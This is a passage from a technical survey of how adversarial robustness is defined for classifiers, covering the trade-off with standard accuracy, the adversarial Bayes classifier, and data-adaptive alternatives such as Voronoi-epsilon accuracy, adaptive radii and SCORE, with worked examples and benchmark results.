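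The ordinary definition gives the same result if some Bayes-optimal classifier meets the margin condition, which rules out label changes within ε of the inputs. Suggala and colleagues prove that if none does, minimising the ordinary objective reduces standard accuracy when λ is large enough.

Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Inputs are spread evenly over both. In the right-hand square 70% of labels are +1, and in the left-hand square 70% are −1. A boundary at x₁ = 0 is Bayes-optimal, with a standard error of 30%, and every input is at least 1 away from it. When they trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples with the ordinary definition, the standard error stayed at 30% for ℓ∞ budgets up to 1. For larger budgets, it rose when λ was large.

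For example, an attacker with a budget of 1.6 can push 30% of the inputs across the boundary in either direction, so those inputs count as errors whatever their label. The other 70% have their usual error rate of 30%, which makes the total error 30% + 21% = 51%. A classifier that always outputs +1 has an error of only 50%, with or without an attack. At λ = 1, the ordinary objective is the error under attack, so it favors the constant classifier, and standard error rises from 30% to 50%. If the boundary itself is the reference, a perturbation that crosses it doesn't count, and the Bayes-optimal classifier keeps its adversarial risk of zero.

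Petersen and Zech reach a similar conclusion with their ground-truth definition. A Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but it may have them if the data leave gaps, because standard accuracy doesn't determine the labels in those gaps. In the two-squares example, a classifier with its boundary at x₁ = 0.9 is as accurate as one with its boundary at 0. But if the boundary at 0 is the reference, an attacker with a budget of 1 can fool the classifier with the boundary at 0.9 on 22.5% of inputs.

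Standard training may therefore fail to produce a robust classifier even when there is no trade-off. Suggala and colleagues prove this for data in which many features are always zero. Gradient descent never changes the random starting weights of those features, so an attacker can exploit them. With high probability, the trained classifier has zero standard error but an adversarial risk of at least 95%. They also construct a linear classifier whose standard error is within two percentage points of the best possible but whose adversarial risk is at least 95%.

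### An unknown or imperfect reference

Like the error-region condition, the new definition needs labels for inputs that nobody has labelled. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) also defines a robust loss relative to a Bayes-optimal predictor, and notes that this loss can't be estimated straightforwardly from a sample of data. Suggala and colleagues suggest querying the reference directly or substituting a network trained on a large amount of related data, though that network may itself have adversarial examples.

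Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, identified the same difficulty in a definition based on probabilities. Under the usual worst-case loss, a model that outputs the exact class probabilities isn't optimally robust, because the loss favours probabilities that stay constant throughout the ball. Their replacement, SCORE, compares the model's probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x′. On a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training pairs, training with SCORE recovered the true probabilities almost exactly, while the usual loss made them too smooth.

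But Pang and colleagues supplied the true probabilities in that example. For real data, they would have had to estimate how these change from point to point, and their first estimates were too noisy. They therefore proved a bound that uses the ordinary comparison. If the error is measured with a true distance between probabilities, then

SCORE error ≤ ordinary robust error + C,

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Lowering the ordinary error lowers this bound, but only up to a point. In another run on their example, C was about 0.12, and once training had pushed the ordinary error below that, the SCORE error began to rise. They used the analysis to choose a different training loss, which produced top-ranked models on RobustBench. That is evidence for the loss, but RobustBench still scores predictions against the original labels,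 so it doesn't test the new definition.

The trade-off returns if the reference isn't Bayes-optimal. Suppose the reference in the two-squares example has its boundary at x₁ = 2 instead of 0. With a budget of 1.6, an attacker can move 15% of inputs from the left-hand square past 0 without changing the reference's label, and each of these adds to the Bayes-optimal classifier's adversarial risk. Copying the reference removes this risk but raises the standard error from 30% to 40%, so the copy is preferable to the Bayes-optimal classifier only when λ is large.

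The trade-off could arise with people as the reference. Suggala and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal reference reasonable because people often supply the labels. But Tsipras and colleagues observe that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a classifier that matched human vision everywhere would have to give up those features and lose some accuracy.

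A defender may also care about the original label whatever the changed features suggest. Suppose y records whether a file is malicious. If an attacker shifts thousands of a malicious file's weak features to values typical of harmless files, the file still does damage. The odds of 3.5 million to one apply only to files that nobody has tampered with, so the defender can't rely on them when attackers are altering files. The theorem describes a real conflict for this defender, and relying on the strong feature is sensible. There is no such reason to keep the original label for a picture that people now read as a different digit.

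### How much accuracy networks lose

Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss on real images by training networks at several budgets. These are their CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞, with the same budget in training and testing:

| Budget | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

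Training on equal numbers of unmodified and adversarial images raised standard accuracy at 8/255 to 84.7%, but lowered adversarial accuracy to 37.6%. Adversarial training reduced standard accuracy much less on MNIST, from 99.3% to 97.4% at ε = 0.3 and not at all at ε = 0.1.

With few training images, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy, especially on MNIST, because it works like extra data and teaches the network to ignore changes that don't matter. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.

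They also looked for weak features directly by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training dropped pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training. The published accuracies for this experiment contain an error, because the adversarially trained classifier's adversarial accuracy on test digits (74.65%) is higher than its standard accuracy (70.05%). The weights still fit the explanation that robust classifiers give up weak features.

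None of this shows that the theorem's label flips cause the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes imply that some classifier could be both correct and robust at the usual perturbation budget on all the images they checked. Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if such a classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when training removes them.

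Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, attributes the trade-off to the classifier rather than the data. In one example, each of n features is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 100,000 features, their sum almost always has the right sign. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000, far more than its typical value of 2,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable to some extent, and one that sums a subset of the features becomes more accurate but less robust as the subset grows. But rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding undoes the attack. Any two different inputs are at least 2 apart under ℓ∞, so the balls don't overlap and the margin condition holds.

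Nakkiran also gives a task with no fix as easy as rounding. One feature reveals the label through a tiny difference in value, and the other features determine the label through a function that is extremely hard to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the revealing feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the hard function, which may take exponential time. A natural image task is unlikely to be that extreme. In experiments by Suggala and colleagues with small perturbation budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger adversarially trained networks had lower standard error, which is consistent with limited capacity being part of the cause.

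The loss of accuracy has persisted. Bunzel compared the defences on RobustBench with networks that had ordinary training:

| Images and budget | Best ordinary network | Average shortfall from the best | Average shortfall from the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.5% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 99.5% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 96.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
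| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 91.0% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairer comparison, though it covers only the 90 defences with an exact match. Even there, the ordinary networks' scores come from other publications with different training recipes, so the differences aren't due only to adversarial training. The gap has also narrowed. On ImageNet, the average defence published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of its time, compared with 13.7 points for the average defence from 2024.

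The newest defence in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, but more recent work still reports a trade-off. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it hard to handle and lists attempts to reduce it, including extra unlabelled data and losses that balance the two aims. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains over a range of budgets that includes zero. A large CIFAR-10 network scored 94.2% on unmodified images and 48.3% at a budget of 8/255. Giving unmodified images more weight in training raised the first figure to 94.6% and lowered the second to 46.6%. For a smaller network, the same change raised both figures slightly, so improving one doesn't always reduce the other.

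### The adversarial Bayes classifier

Experiments can't easily show how much accuracy is lost because of the definition and how much because of limited data and imperfect training. Theorists therefore assume the data distribution is fully known and study the adversarial Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible adversarial risk under the ordinary ball-based definition. If its standard accuracy is lower than that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the difference is due to the definition alone.

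The classifier with the lowest error under attack is harder to find than the Bayes-optimal classifier. The penalty at each input depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout the ball around it, so we can't choose the best label for each input separately. It isn't obvious that a best classifier exists, but Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) gave general conditions under which one does in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*.

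*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) builds on an earlier minimax theorem. Under this theorem, the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach equals the highest Bayes error an attacker can force by moving the inputs of each class by at most ε.

This theorem solves the example of Tsipras and colleagues. With a budget of η, the attacker can shift the weak features of both classes to a mean of zero. These features then carry no information about the class, and the best guess from the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, so no classifier can have an adversarial risk below 5%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a risk of exactly 5% for any budget below 1, which makes it an adversarial Bayes classifier for budgets from η up to 1. Minimizing adversarial risk therefore lowers standard accuracy by about five points, even at a budget of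 η, which is half the budget in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

Other distributions have no such trade-off. Frank considers two equally common classes with a single feature, which follows a bell curve of the same width in each class but with a different mean. The Bayes-optimal boundary is halfway between the means, and it also minimises adversarial risk for every ε up to half the distance between them. For larger ε, a constant classifier has the lowest adversarial risk.

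The bell curves overlap, so this example violates the margin condition, yet it has no trade-off. This is consistent with the theorem of Suggala and colleagues, which guarantees a loss of accuracy only when λ is large enough. Adversarial risk corresponds to λ = 1. With means of −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 1 and perturbations of up to 0.5, a constant classifier does better than the boundary halfway between the means once λ exceeds about 2.3.

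The boundary does move if the curves have the same mean but different widths. Suppose both classes are equally common and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the label +1 and 3 for the label −1. The best classifier outputs +1 between −b and b. For a budget of 0.5, Frank's condition for the boundary gives these results:

| Classifier | b | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
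|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.57 | 74.2% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial Bayes | 2.24 | 71.5% | 64.0% |

The +1 inputs are concentrated around zero and the −1 inputs are spread thinly, so widening the interval protects many +1 inputs and exposes fewer −1 inputs.

With several features, bell curves of equal width can also produce a trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy in a setting of this kind, even with unlimited data, because it weights the features differently from the Bayes-optimal classifier. For example, two independent features might have standard deviation 1 and class means of (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). The Bayes-optimal classifier uses both features and has a standard accuracy of 98.0%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can cancel the weaker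 feature's average contribution, so the most robust linear classifier ignores that feature. This raises adversarial accuracy from 92.7% to 93.3% and lowers standard accuracy to 97.7%.

Some of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable, because several classifiers can share the lowest adversarial risk but differ in standard accuracy. In another of Frank's examples, the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the label is +1 with probability 25% below zero and 75% above it. For ε = 0.3, every boundary between −0.3 and 0.3 gives an adversarial accuracy of 52.5%. Standard accuracy is 75% with the boundary at 0 but only 67.5% with it at 0.3. Minimizing adversarial risk alone therefore doesn't favor the boundary at 0 over the one at 0.3.

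Ties also affect whether training finds an adversarial Bayes classifier. The losses normally used in training are convex functions of the score. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) explains that, for data with a probability density, driving such a loss to its minimum is certain to minimise adversarial risk only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, apart from differences that never affect the risk. The paper also bounds how quickly the adversarial risk approaches its minimum as the loss approaches its own.

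Morris and colleagues bound how far the boundary can move when the budget is small. The regions that the two classifiers label +1 differ by a distance of at most a constant times ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. An earlier bound for the same problem grew with ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, ε^(1/(d+2)) is about 0.999 and √ε is about 0.18, so the earlier bound was almost useless for images.

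We can still conclude little about actual image classifiers from the new bounds. The constants typically grow with the number of features, and the theorem assumes that all kinds of inputs can occur, with no gaps between the classes. For finite data, the required number of samples grows like ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 samples. Whether a budget is small also depends on how far apart the classes are. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, 0.06 is tiny compared with the strong feature but twice what an attacker needs to erase the weak ones.

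All these losses arise when the ball around every input is the same size. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) instead lets the region vary with the data, and proves that a classifier can then be robust throughout each region and still match Bayes-optimal accuracy.

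## Definitions that fit the allowed region to the data

The epsilon-ball definition uses the same ε for every input. That works if the classes are about equally far apart everywhere. Otherwise, an ε small enough for places where the classes are close together leaves large areas untested elsewhere. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* has an example with four points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) are labeled 0, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) are labeled 1. The two points on the left are only 0.2 apart, so no classifier can be robust at both once ε reaches 0.1. With a slightly smaller ε, a classifier with its boundary at x₂ = 1 is robust at all four points. But on the right, that boundary is only 0.1 above (1, 0.9), although a boundary halfway between the two points there would be 0.55 from each.

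Researchers have tried to fix this by fitting the size or shape of each region to the data, or by allowing the correct answer to vary inside it.

### Cutting the ball between data points

The Voronoi cell of a data point contains every input that is closer to it than to any other data point. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, combine these cells with the epsilon-ball. Their attacker may change x into x′ only if

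d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and d(x, x′) < d(z, x′) for every other data point z.

Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy is the share of data points for which the classifier gives the correct label throughout this region. It applies to a fixed, finite set of points, each with a single label.

Their example uses ℓ2 distance and includes the points (1, 1) in class A and (2, 1) in class B. With ε = 1, each point lies in the other's ball, so a classifier that is robust at (1, 1) has to misclassify (2, 1) as class A. The Voronoi condition cuts both balls along the line x₁ = 1.5. The allowed region for (1, 1) is then the part of its ball to the left of the line, about 80% of the area, and the allowed region for (2, 1) is the part of its ball to the right. An attacker who starts at (1, 1) can still reach (1.4, 1) but not (1.6, 1).

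For these two points and ε = 1, three classifiers score as follows:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Ordinary adversarial accuracy | Voronoi-epsilon accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to the left of x₁ = 1.5, B to the right | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A to the left of x₁ = 1.2, B to the right | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier that ignores its input scores best on ordinary adversarial accuracy, but under the Voronoi rule the best classifier is the one with its boundary halfway between the points, at 1.5. The classifier with its boundary at 1.2 fails at (1, 1) because it mislabels the strip between 1.2 and 1.5.

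An ε below 0.5 would also avoid the conflict. Kim and colleagues object that a small ε tests only local robustness. Their data include an isolated point at (−2, 1). With ε = 0.5, nobody checks the ring between distances 0.5 and 1 from that point, where an attacker may find errors.

The Voronoi rule covers almost the same inputs as the balls. If x′ is within ε of x but its nearest data point is z, it is also within ε of z, so it belongs to z's region. The rule excludes only inputs with more than one nearest data point. Otherwise, it only determines which label each input should get.

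### Small budgets and crowded data

Let D be the smallest distance between any two data points. If ε is less than D/2, Voronoi-epsilon accuracy equals ordinary adversarial accuracy. To see why, take any x′ in the ball around x and any other data point z. By the triangle inequality,

d(z, x′) ≥ d(x, z) − d(x, x′) ≥ D − ε > ε ≥ d(x, x′).

x′ is closer to x than to z, so the Voronoi condition removes nothing from the ball. For the points (1, 1) and (2, 1), the two scores are equal for every ε below 0.5.

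On real data, this guarantee may cover only very small budgets, because D also takes into account pairs from the same class. Two nearly identical photographs of one dog make D tiny, even if all the dog photographs are far from the cat photographs.

The Voronoi rule also divides the region between two such photographs, even though they have the same label and so don't conflict. Suppose a classifier mislabels one small spot that lies in the balls of 100 points from class A. All 100 points fail under the ordinary definition, but only the point whose cell contains the spot fails under the Voronoi rule. An error in a crowded part of the data therefore lowers the score less than the same error in a sparse part, and someone could raise the score by adding near-copies of existing points.

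### The nearest-neighbour classifier

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest data point. Kim and colleagues prove that this classifier gets the best possible score on the training data as ε grows without limit.

If a data point x has the label c, any x′ in its region is closer to x than to any other data point, so the nearest-neighbour classifier gives x′ the label c. The classifier is therefore right throughout every region and scores 100% at every ε.

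Suppose another classifier also scores 100% in the limit. Raising ε only adds inputs to the regions, so the score can never rise with ε, and this classifier must score 100% at every ε. Any input without a tie has a single closest data point x and enters x's region once ε is large enough, so the classifier must give it x's label. The classifier therefore agrees with the nearest-neighbour classifier everywhere except at ties.

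With a large ε, the score therefore measures how closely a classifier agrees with nearest-neighbour classification under the chosen distance, as Kim and colleagues conclude. They add that ordinary adversarial accuracy measures the same agreement when ε is small enough for the two scores to coincide, so many defences are in effect learning to give points close to the data the label of their nearest neighbour.

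Copying the nearest neighbour is not always a good aim. If the training points are labelled by coin toss, the nearest-neighbour classifier still scores 100% on them, but it correctly classifies only about half of new points labelled the same way. Kim and colleagues leave generalisation out of their analysis.

Computing the score on a test set doesn't fill this gap, because the classifier that copies the test labels then scores best. Suppose the training points are (1, 1) and (2, 1), as before, and the test points are (1.2, 1) in class A and (2, 1) in class B. The nearest-neighbour classifier built from the training data has its boundary at 1.5, but the test cells meet at 1.6. For any ε above 0.3, the classifier fails at (1.2, 1) and scores 50%, though it labels both test points correctly and has a sensible boundary.

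Faults in the distance also affect the score. Suppose a data set contains the striped picture described earlier and a plain grey one. After a shift of one pixel, the striped picture is an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from the original but 0.5 from the grey one. If ε is 0.5 or more, a classifier's score drops unless it labels the shifted stripes as plain.

Kim and colleagues allow any distance, including a learned one. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026), which trains a distance for nearest-neighbour classification, proves that a perturbation δ leaves the prediction unchanged if

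2κ‖δ‖₂ < d_miss − d_hit.

Here d_hit is the learned distance to the closest training point of the predicted class, d_miss is the distance to the closest point of any other class, and κ limits how fast the learned distance can change as the input moves. With κ = 2, d_hit = 1 and d_miss = 3, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the prediction. This holds even if the prediction is wrong because the learned distance puts the wrong class closest.

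### Voronoi cells in training

In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) had already used Voronoi cells to train networks, without an ε. They chose the cells because these leave no gaps. They model each class as a thin sheet in the space of all possible inputs, and a robust classifier has to be right in a layer around the whole sheet. If that layer extends in many directions away from the sheet, balls around a finite number of training points cover only a tiny part of it.

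For two parallel flat sheets with k dimensions each, they compare the nearest-neighbour classifier with a method that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls. The second method needs more training points by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2), which increases 32-fold with every ten extra dimensions. A real network may also label points outside the balls correctly, so the practical difference could be much smaller.

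In their experiments, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell let the attacker change an image until the next step would bring it closer to a training image of another class than to the original. They checked the ten nearest images from each other class. They ignored images from the same class because they saw no benefit in stopping the attacker from moving closer to those. Ignoring them avoids the unnecessary restrictions that the later definition by Kim and colleagues places on the allowed region.

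On MNIST, at budgets up to ε = 0.3, the new network was about as robust as the one Mądry and colleagues had trained for ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4, it scored 76.3%, against 2.6% for the older network. On CIFAR-10, both networks averaged 29% over the range of budgets, but the new one was less accurate on unmodified images and more robust to large perturbations.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested on MNIST with only the fast gradient sign method and one basic iterative attack, so the true adversarial accuracy may be lower than reported. It is also unclear whether a classifier should keep its label at ε = 0.4, because hand edits within that limit usually changed the digit people saw.

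*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, by Robi Bhattacharjee and Kamalika Chaudhuri, applies the same idea to a whole data distribution instead of a sample. The region around x contains every point that is closer to x than to any input with a different Bayes-optimal label. A classifier can be robust throughout these regions without losing accuracy, but Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that robustness would reduce accuracy if the region around every input were larger.

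They also ask which methods approach this ideal as the training set grows. A vote among the k nearest neighbours does if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training points. For ordinary accuracy, k can grow more slowly, because a few errors scattered around x don't matter, whereas a robust classifier has to be right at every point of the region. The single-nearest-neighbour classifier, which wins under Kim and colleagues' score, doesn't approach the ideal when labels are noisy, because it copies every mislabelled training point.

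### A separate radius for each input

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, keep the ball but let its radius depend on the data distribution. They take the radius from a particular Bayes-optimal classifier. Many classifiers are Bayes-optimal, because accuracy doesn't determine the labels of points where no input occurs. They choose the one that gives each such point the label of the nearest point where inputs do occur, and call it the margin-canonical Bayes predictor. Its boundary runs along the middle of any gap between the classes.

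Let B_h(x) be the largest ball around x on which a classifier h gives a single label, and let B*(x) be the same ball for the margin-canonical predictor. The adaptive robust loss at an input x with the label y is

1 if h(x) ≠ y or if B*(x) extends beyond B_h(x), and 0 otherwise.

A classifier must therefore be right at x and constant on a ball at least as large as the predictor's. The predictor always meets the second condition, so its adaptive loss equals its standard error. Adaptive loss is never lower than standard error, and the predictor has the lowest possible standard error, so it also has the lowest possible adaptive loss, which removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by construction.

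In the earlier example of two squares, the predictor's boundary is at x₁ = 0 and its standard error is 30%. The required radius is 1 at the inner edge of each square and 3 at the outer edge. The predictor's adaptive loss is also 30%.

The exact definition has no tolerance for small errors, though. If the boundary moves to x₁ = 0.001, every input in the right-hand square is 0.001 too close to it and fails. The loss rises from 30% to 65%, although the classifier is almost identical and just as accurate. In their study of convergence, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri avoid this by shrinking each region slightly, which leaves a gap between the regions of different classes.

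A fixed radius is sometimes good enough. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of Chowdhury and Urner's paper, proves that if at most 1% of inputs lie within ε of the predictor's boundary, the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is at most one percentage point less accurate than the best classifier.

Since nobody knows the true predictor for real data, Chowdhury and Urner substitute a radius that anyone can compute from a labelled data set. With ρ(x) for the distance from x to the nearest data point with a different label, the radius is

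r(x) = c·ρ(x).

If c is at most ½, the balls around differently labelled points never overlap. With c = ½, the four points from the start of this section get radii of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

The same radii can guide training. Chowdhury and Urner add random points from each ball to the training data, with the label of the centre. They prove that this keeps the nearest-neighbour method consistent for c up to ½ if every input has one definite label. A consistent method's error approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. But the theorem is about standard error and doesn't establish that the adaptive loss falls. The number of examples in the proof also grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes the theorem useless for images.

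Chowdhury and Urner tested the method with c = ⅔ on five two-dimensional patterns and six small tables of real data, comparing it with several fixed radii and with no added points. The adaptive radius gave the lowest standard error, or tied for it, on 10 of the 11 data sets, and the lowest adaptive loss on 6. These results are encouraging but limited, because some of the test sets were tiny and the adaptive loss was estimated from ten random points per ball. A worst-case attack could easily find errors that those points miss.

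### Letting the correct answer vary inside the ball

Pang and colleagues leave the region alone and change what the classifier should output there. They write p for the true class probabilities and q for the model's. To compare the two, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ. With B(x) for the allowed region, the two errors are:

ordinary robust error = E[ max KL(p at x ‖ q at x′) over x′ in B(x) ]

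SCORE = E[ max KL(p at x′ ‖ q at x′) over x′ in B(x) ]

SCORE stands for self-consistent robust error. Suppose the region contains only x and one other point, x′, and the true probability of class A is 0.9 at x and 0.6 at x′.

| Model's probability of A at x and x′ | Ordinary robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, the true values | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.31 |

The ordinary error favours the model that ignores the change, while SCORE favours the one that gives the true probabilities.

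Both models predict class A at both points, so they get the same count of right and wrong labels. Pang and colleagues turn SCORE into such a count by comparing the predicted label at x′ with the most probable true label at x′, as the error-region condition does. They then assume that the true label is constant throughout the ball, which makes the count identical to ordinary adversarial accuracy, and they leave the standard test unchanged. That assumption is false in the example of (1, 1) and (2, 1) with ε = 1, where the standard test still gives a higher score to the classifier that always answers A.

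Under SCORE, B(x) could in principle be any set, such as all images with a meaning similar to that of x, because the correct answer changes with x′. But someone would have to supply that answer for every image in the set.

Pang and colleagues trained with an ordinary robust error instead, and used their bounds to choose how to measure it. The true distances covered by the simplest bound worked poorly. With the ℓ1 distance between probabilities, a small CIFAR-10 network reached at most 47.8% accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 54.6% for squared error. A second bound covers squared error, so they replaced the KL divergence with it. These are some of their results under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

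| Images and network | Standard accuracy: KL | Standard accuracy: squared error | Adversarial accuracy: KL | Adversarial accuracy: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 82.5% | 82.8% | 48.4% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.9% | 88.6% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 60.5% | 64.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% |

The large networks, which trained on an extra million generated images, gained accuracy on unmodified images and lost no robustness, but Pang and colleagues had chosen a relatively small weight on robustness as well as changing the loss function. For the small network, they also capped the loss, though squared error without the cap also raised adversarial accuracy, to 49.4%.

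A trade-off between standard and adversarial accuracy remained. In a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, halving the weight on robustness from 4 to 2 raised standard accuracy from 87.9% to 89.3% and lowered adversarial accuracy from 61.1% to 60.1%. Pang and colleagues attribute the remaining trade-off to limited training data, a limit their definition doesn't remove.

### What each definition requires

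| Definition | Information the exact definition needs | Practical substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Voronoi-epsilon accuracy | Labelled data points, a distance and ε | None needed |
| Adaptive robust loss | Where inputs can occur, their Bayes-optimal labels and a distance | c times the distance to the nearest data point with a different label |
| SCORE | The true class probabilities at every point of the region | The labels of the original inputs |

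Only Kim and colleagues give a definition that researchers can apply to real data without modifying it. Unlike the definition of Suggala and colleagues, it needs no reference classifier. Large data sets are still manageable, because a data point more than 2ε from x can't cut the ball around x. If too many points are within that distance, an evaluator can use only the nearest few. Ignoring the others makes the region too large and gives a lower bound on the score, while shrinking the ball until the others no longer matter gives an upper bound. Either way, the evaluator still has to search the region for errors and faces all the limits of attacks and certificates.

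The definition is easy to compute because it treats the label of the nearest data point as the true label. Chowdhury and Urner's substitute similarly extends each data point's label over a distance set by other data points. Pang and colleagues' substitute uses the label of the original input. In all three cases, the score is calculated without the true label at x′.

Existing measurements suggest that distances between data points are a poor guide to where people would change the label. With c = ½, the class distances that Yang and colleagues measured would give every CIFAR-10 training image an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. At a distance of 0.1, Sharif and colleagues' participants correctly labelled only 36% of the deliberately misleading images. For MNIST, the smallest radius would be about 0.37, but hand edits at 0.3 changed the label people gave to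 26% of digits. The adaptive balls of different classes don't overlap, but they can still contain images that people would put in another class.

The same measurements suggest that these repairs would change little on current benchmarks. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the balls around training images of different classes don't meet, so a Voronoi cut has no conflict to resolve. Yang and colleagues instead look for the cause of the lost accuracy in training methods. Their robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, and adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap.

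### Work from 2025 and 2026

Most experiments still use one radius for all inputs, such as the 8/255 that Salvatore and colleagues use for CIFAR images. Zhao defines a local robust radius that varies by input, but it measures how far from the input the classifier's prediction stays the same, not how far it should.

Learning theory allows a more flexible definition of the allowed region. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) studies how many examples a robust learner needs. It gives each input x its own set of allowed changes, U(x). Its example is a ball with one small radius for all inputs. The theory takes U as given, so someone still has to decide which changes to allow.

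*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) makes the exact radius matter less. It compares a learner's loss under the actual set of changes with the lowest loss possible under a larger reference set. Suppose the actual radius is 0.4 in the example of (1, 1) and (2, 1). With a reference radius of 0.45, some classifier is robust at both points, so a good learner must produce one that is robust at both under the actual radius. If the reference radius is 0.6 instead, no classifier is robust at both, and the learner may fail at one. This tolerance helps when the radius is slightly wrong, but not when different inputs need very different radii.

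*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) considers random perturbations whose distribution is unknown and may depend on the input. A norm ball still usually limits their size.

Unlike Chowdhury and Urner, Morris and colleagues keep one ε for all inputs. Their bounds on how far the boundary can move hold for any norm, but they assume the learner can choose very complex boundaries. A simpler classifier may lose more accuracy.
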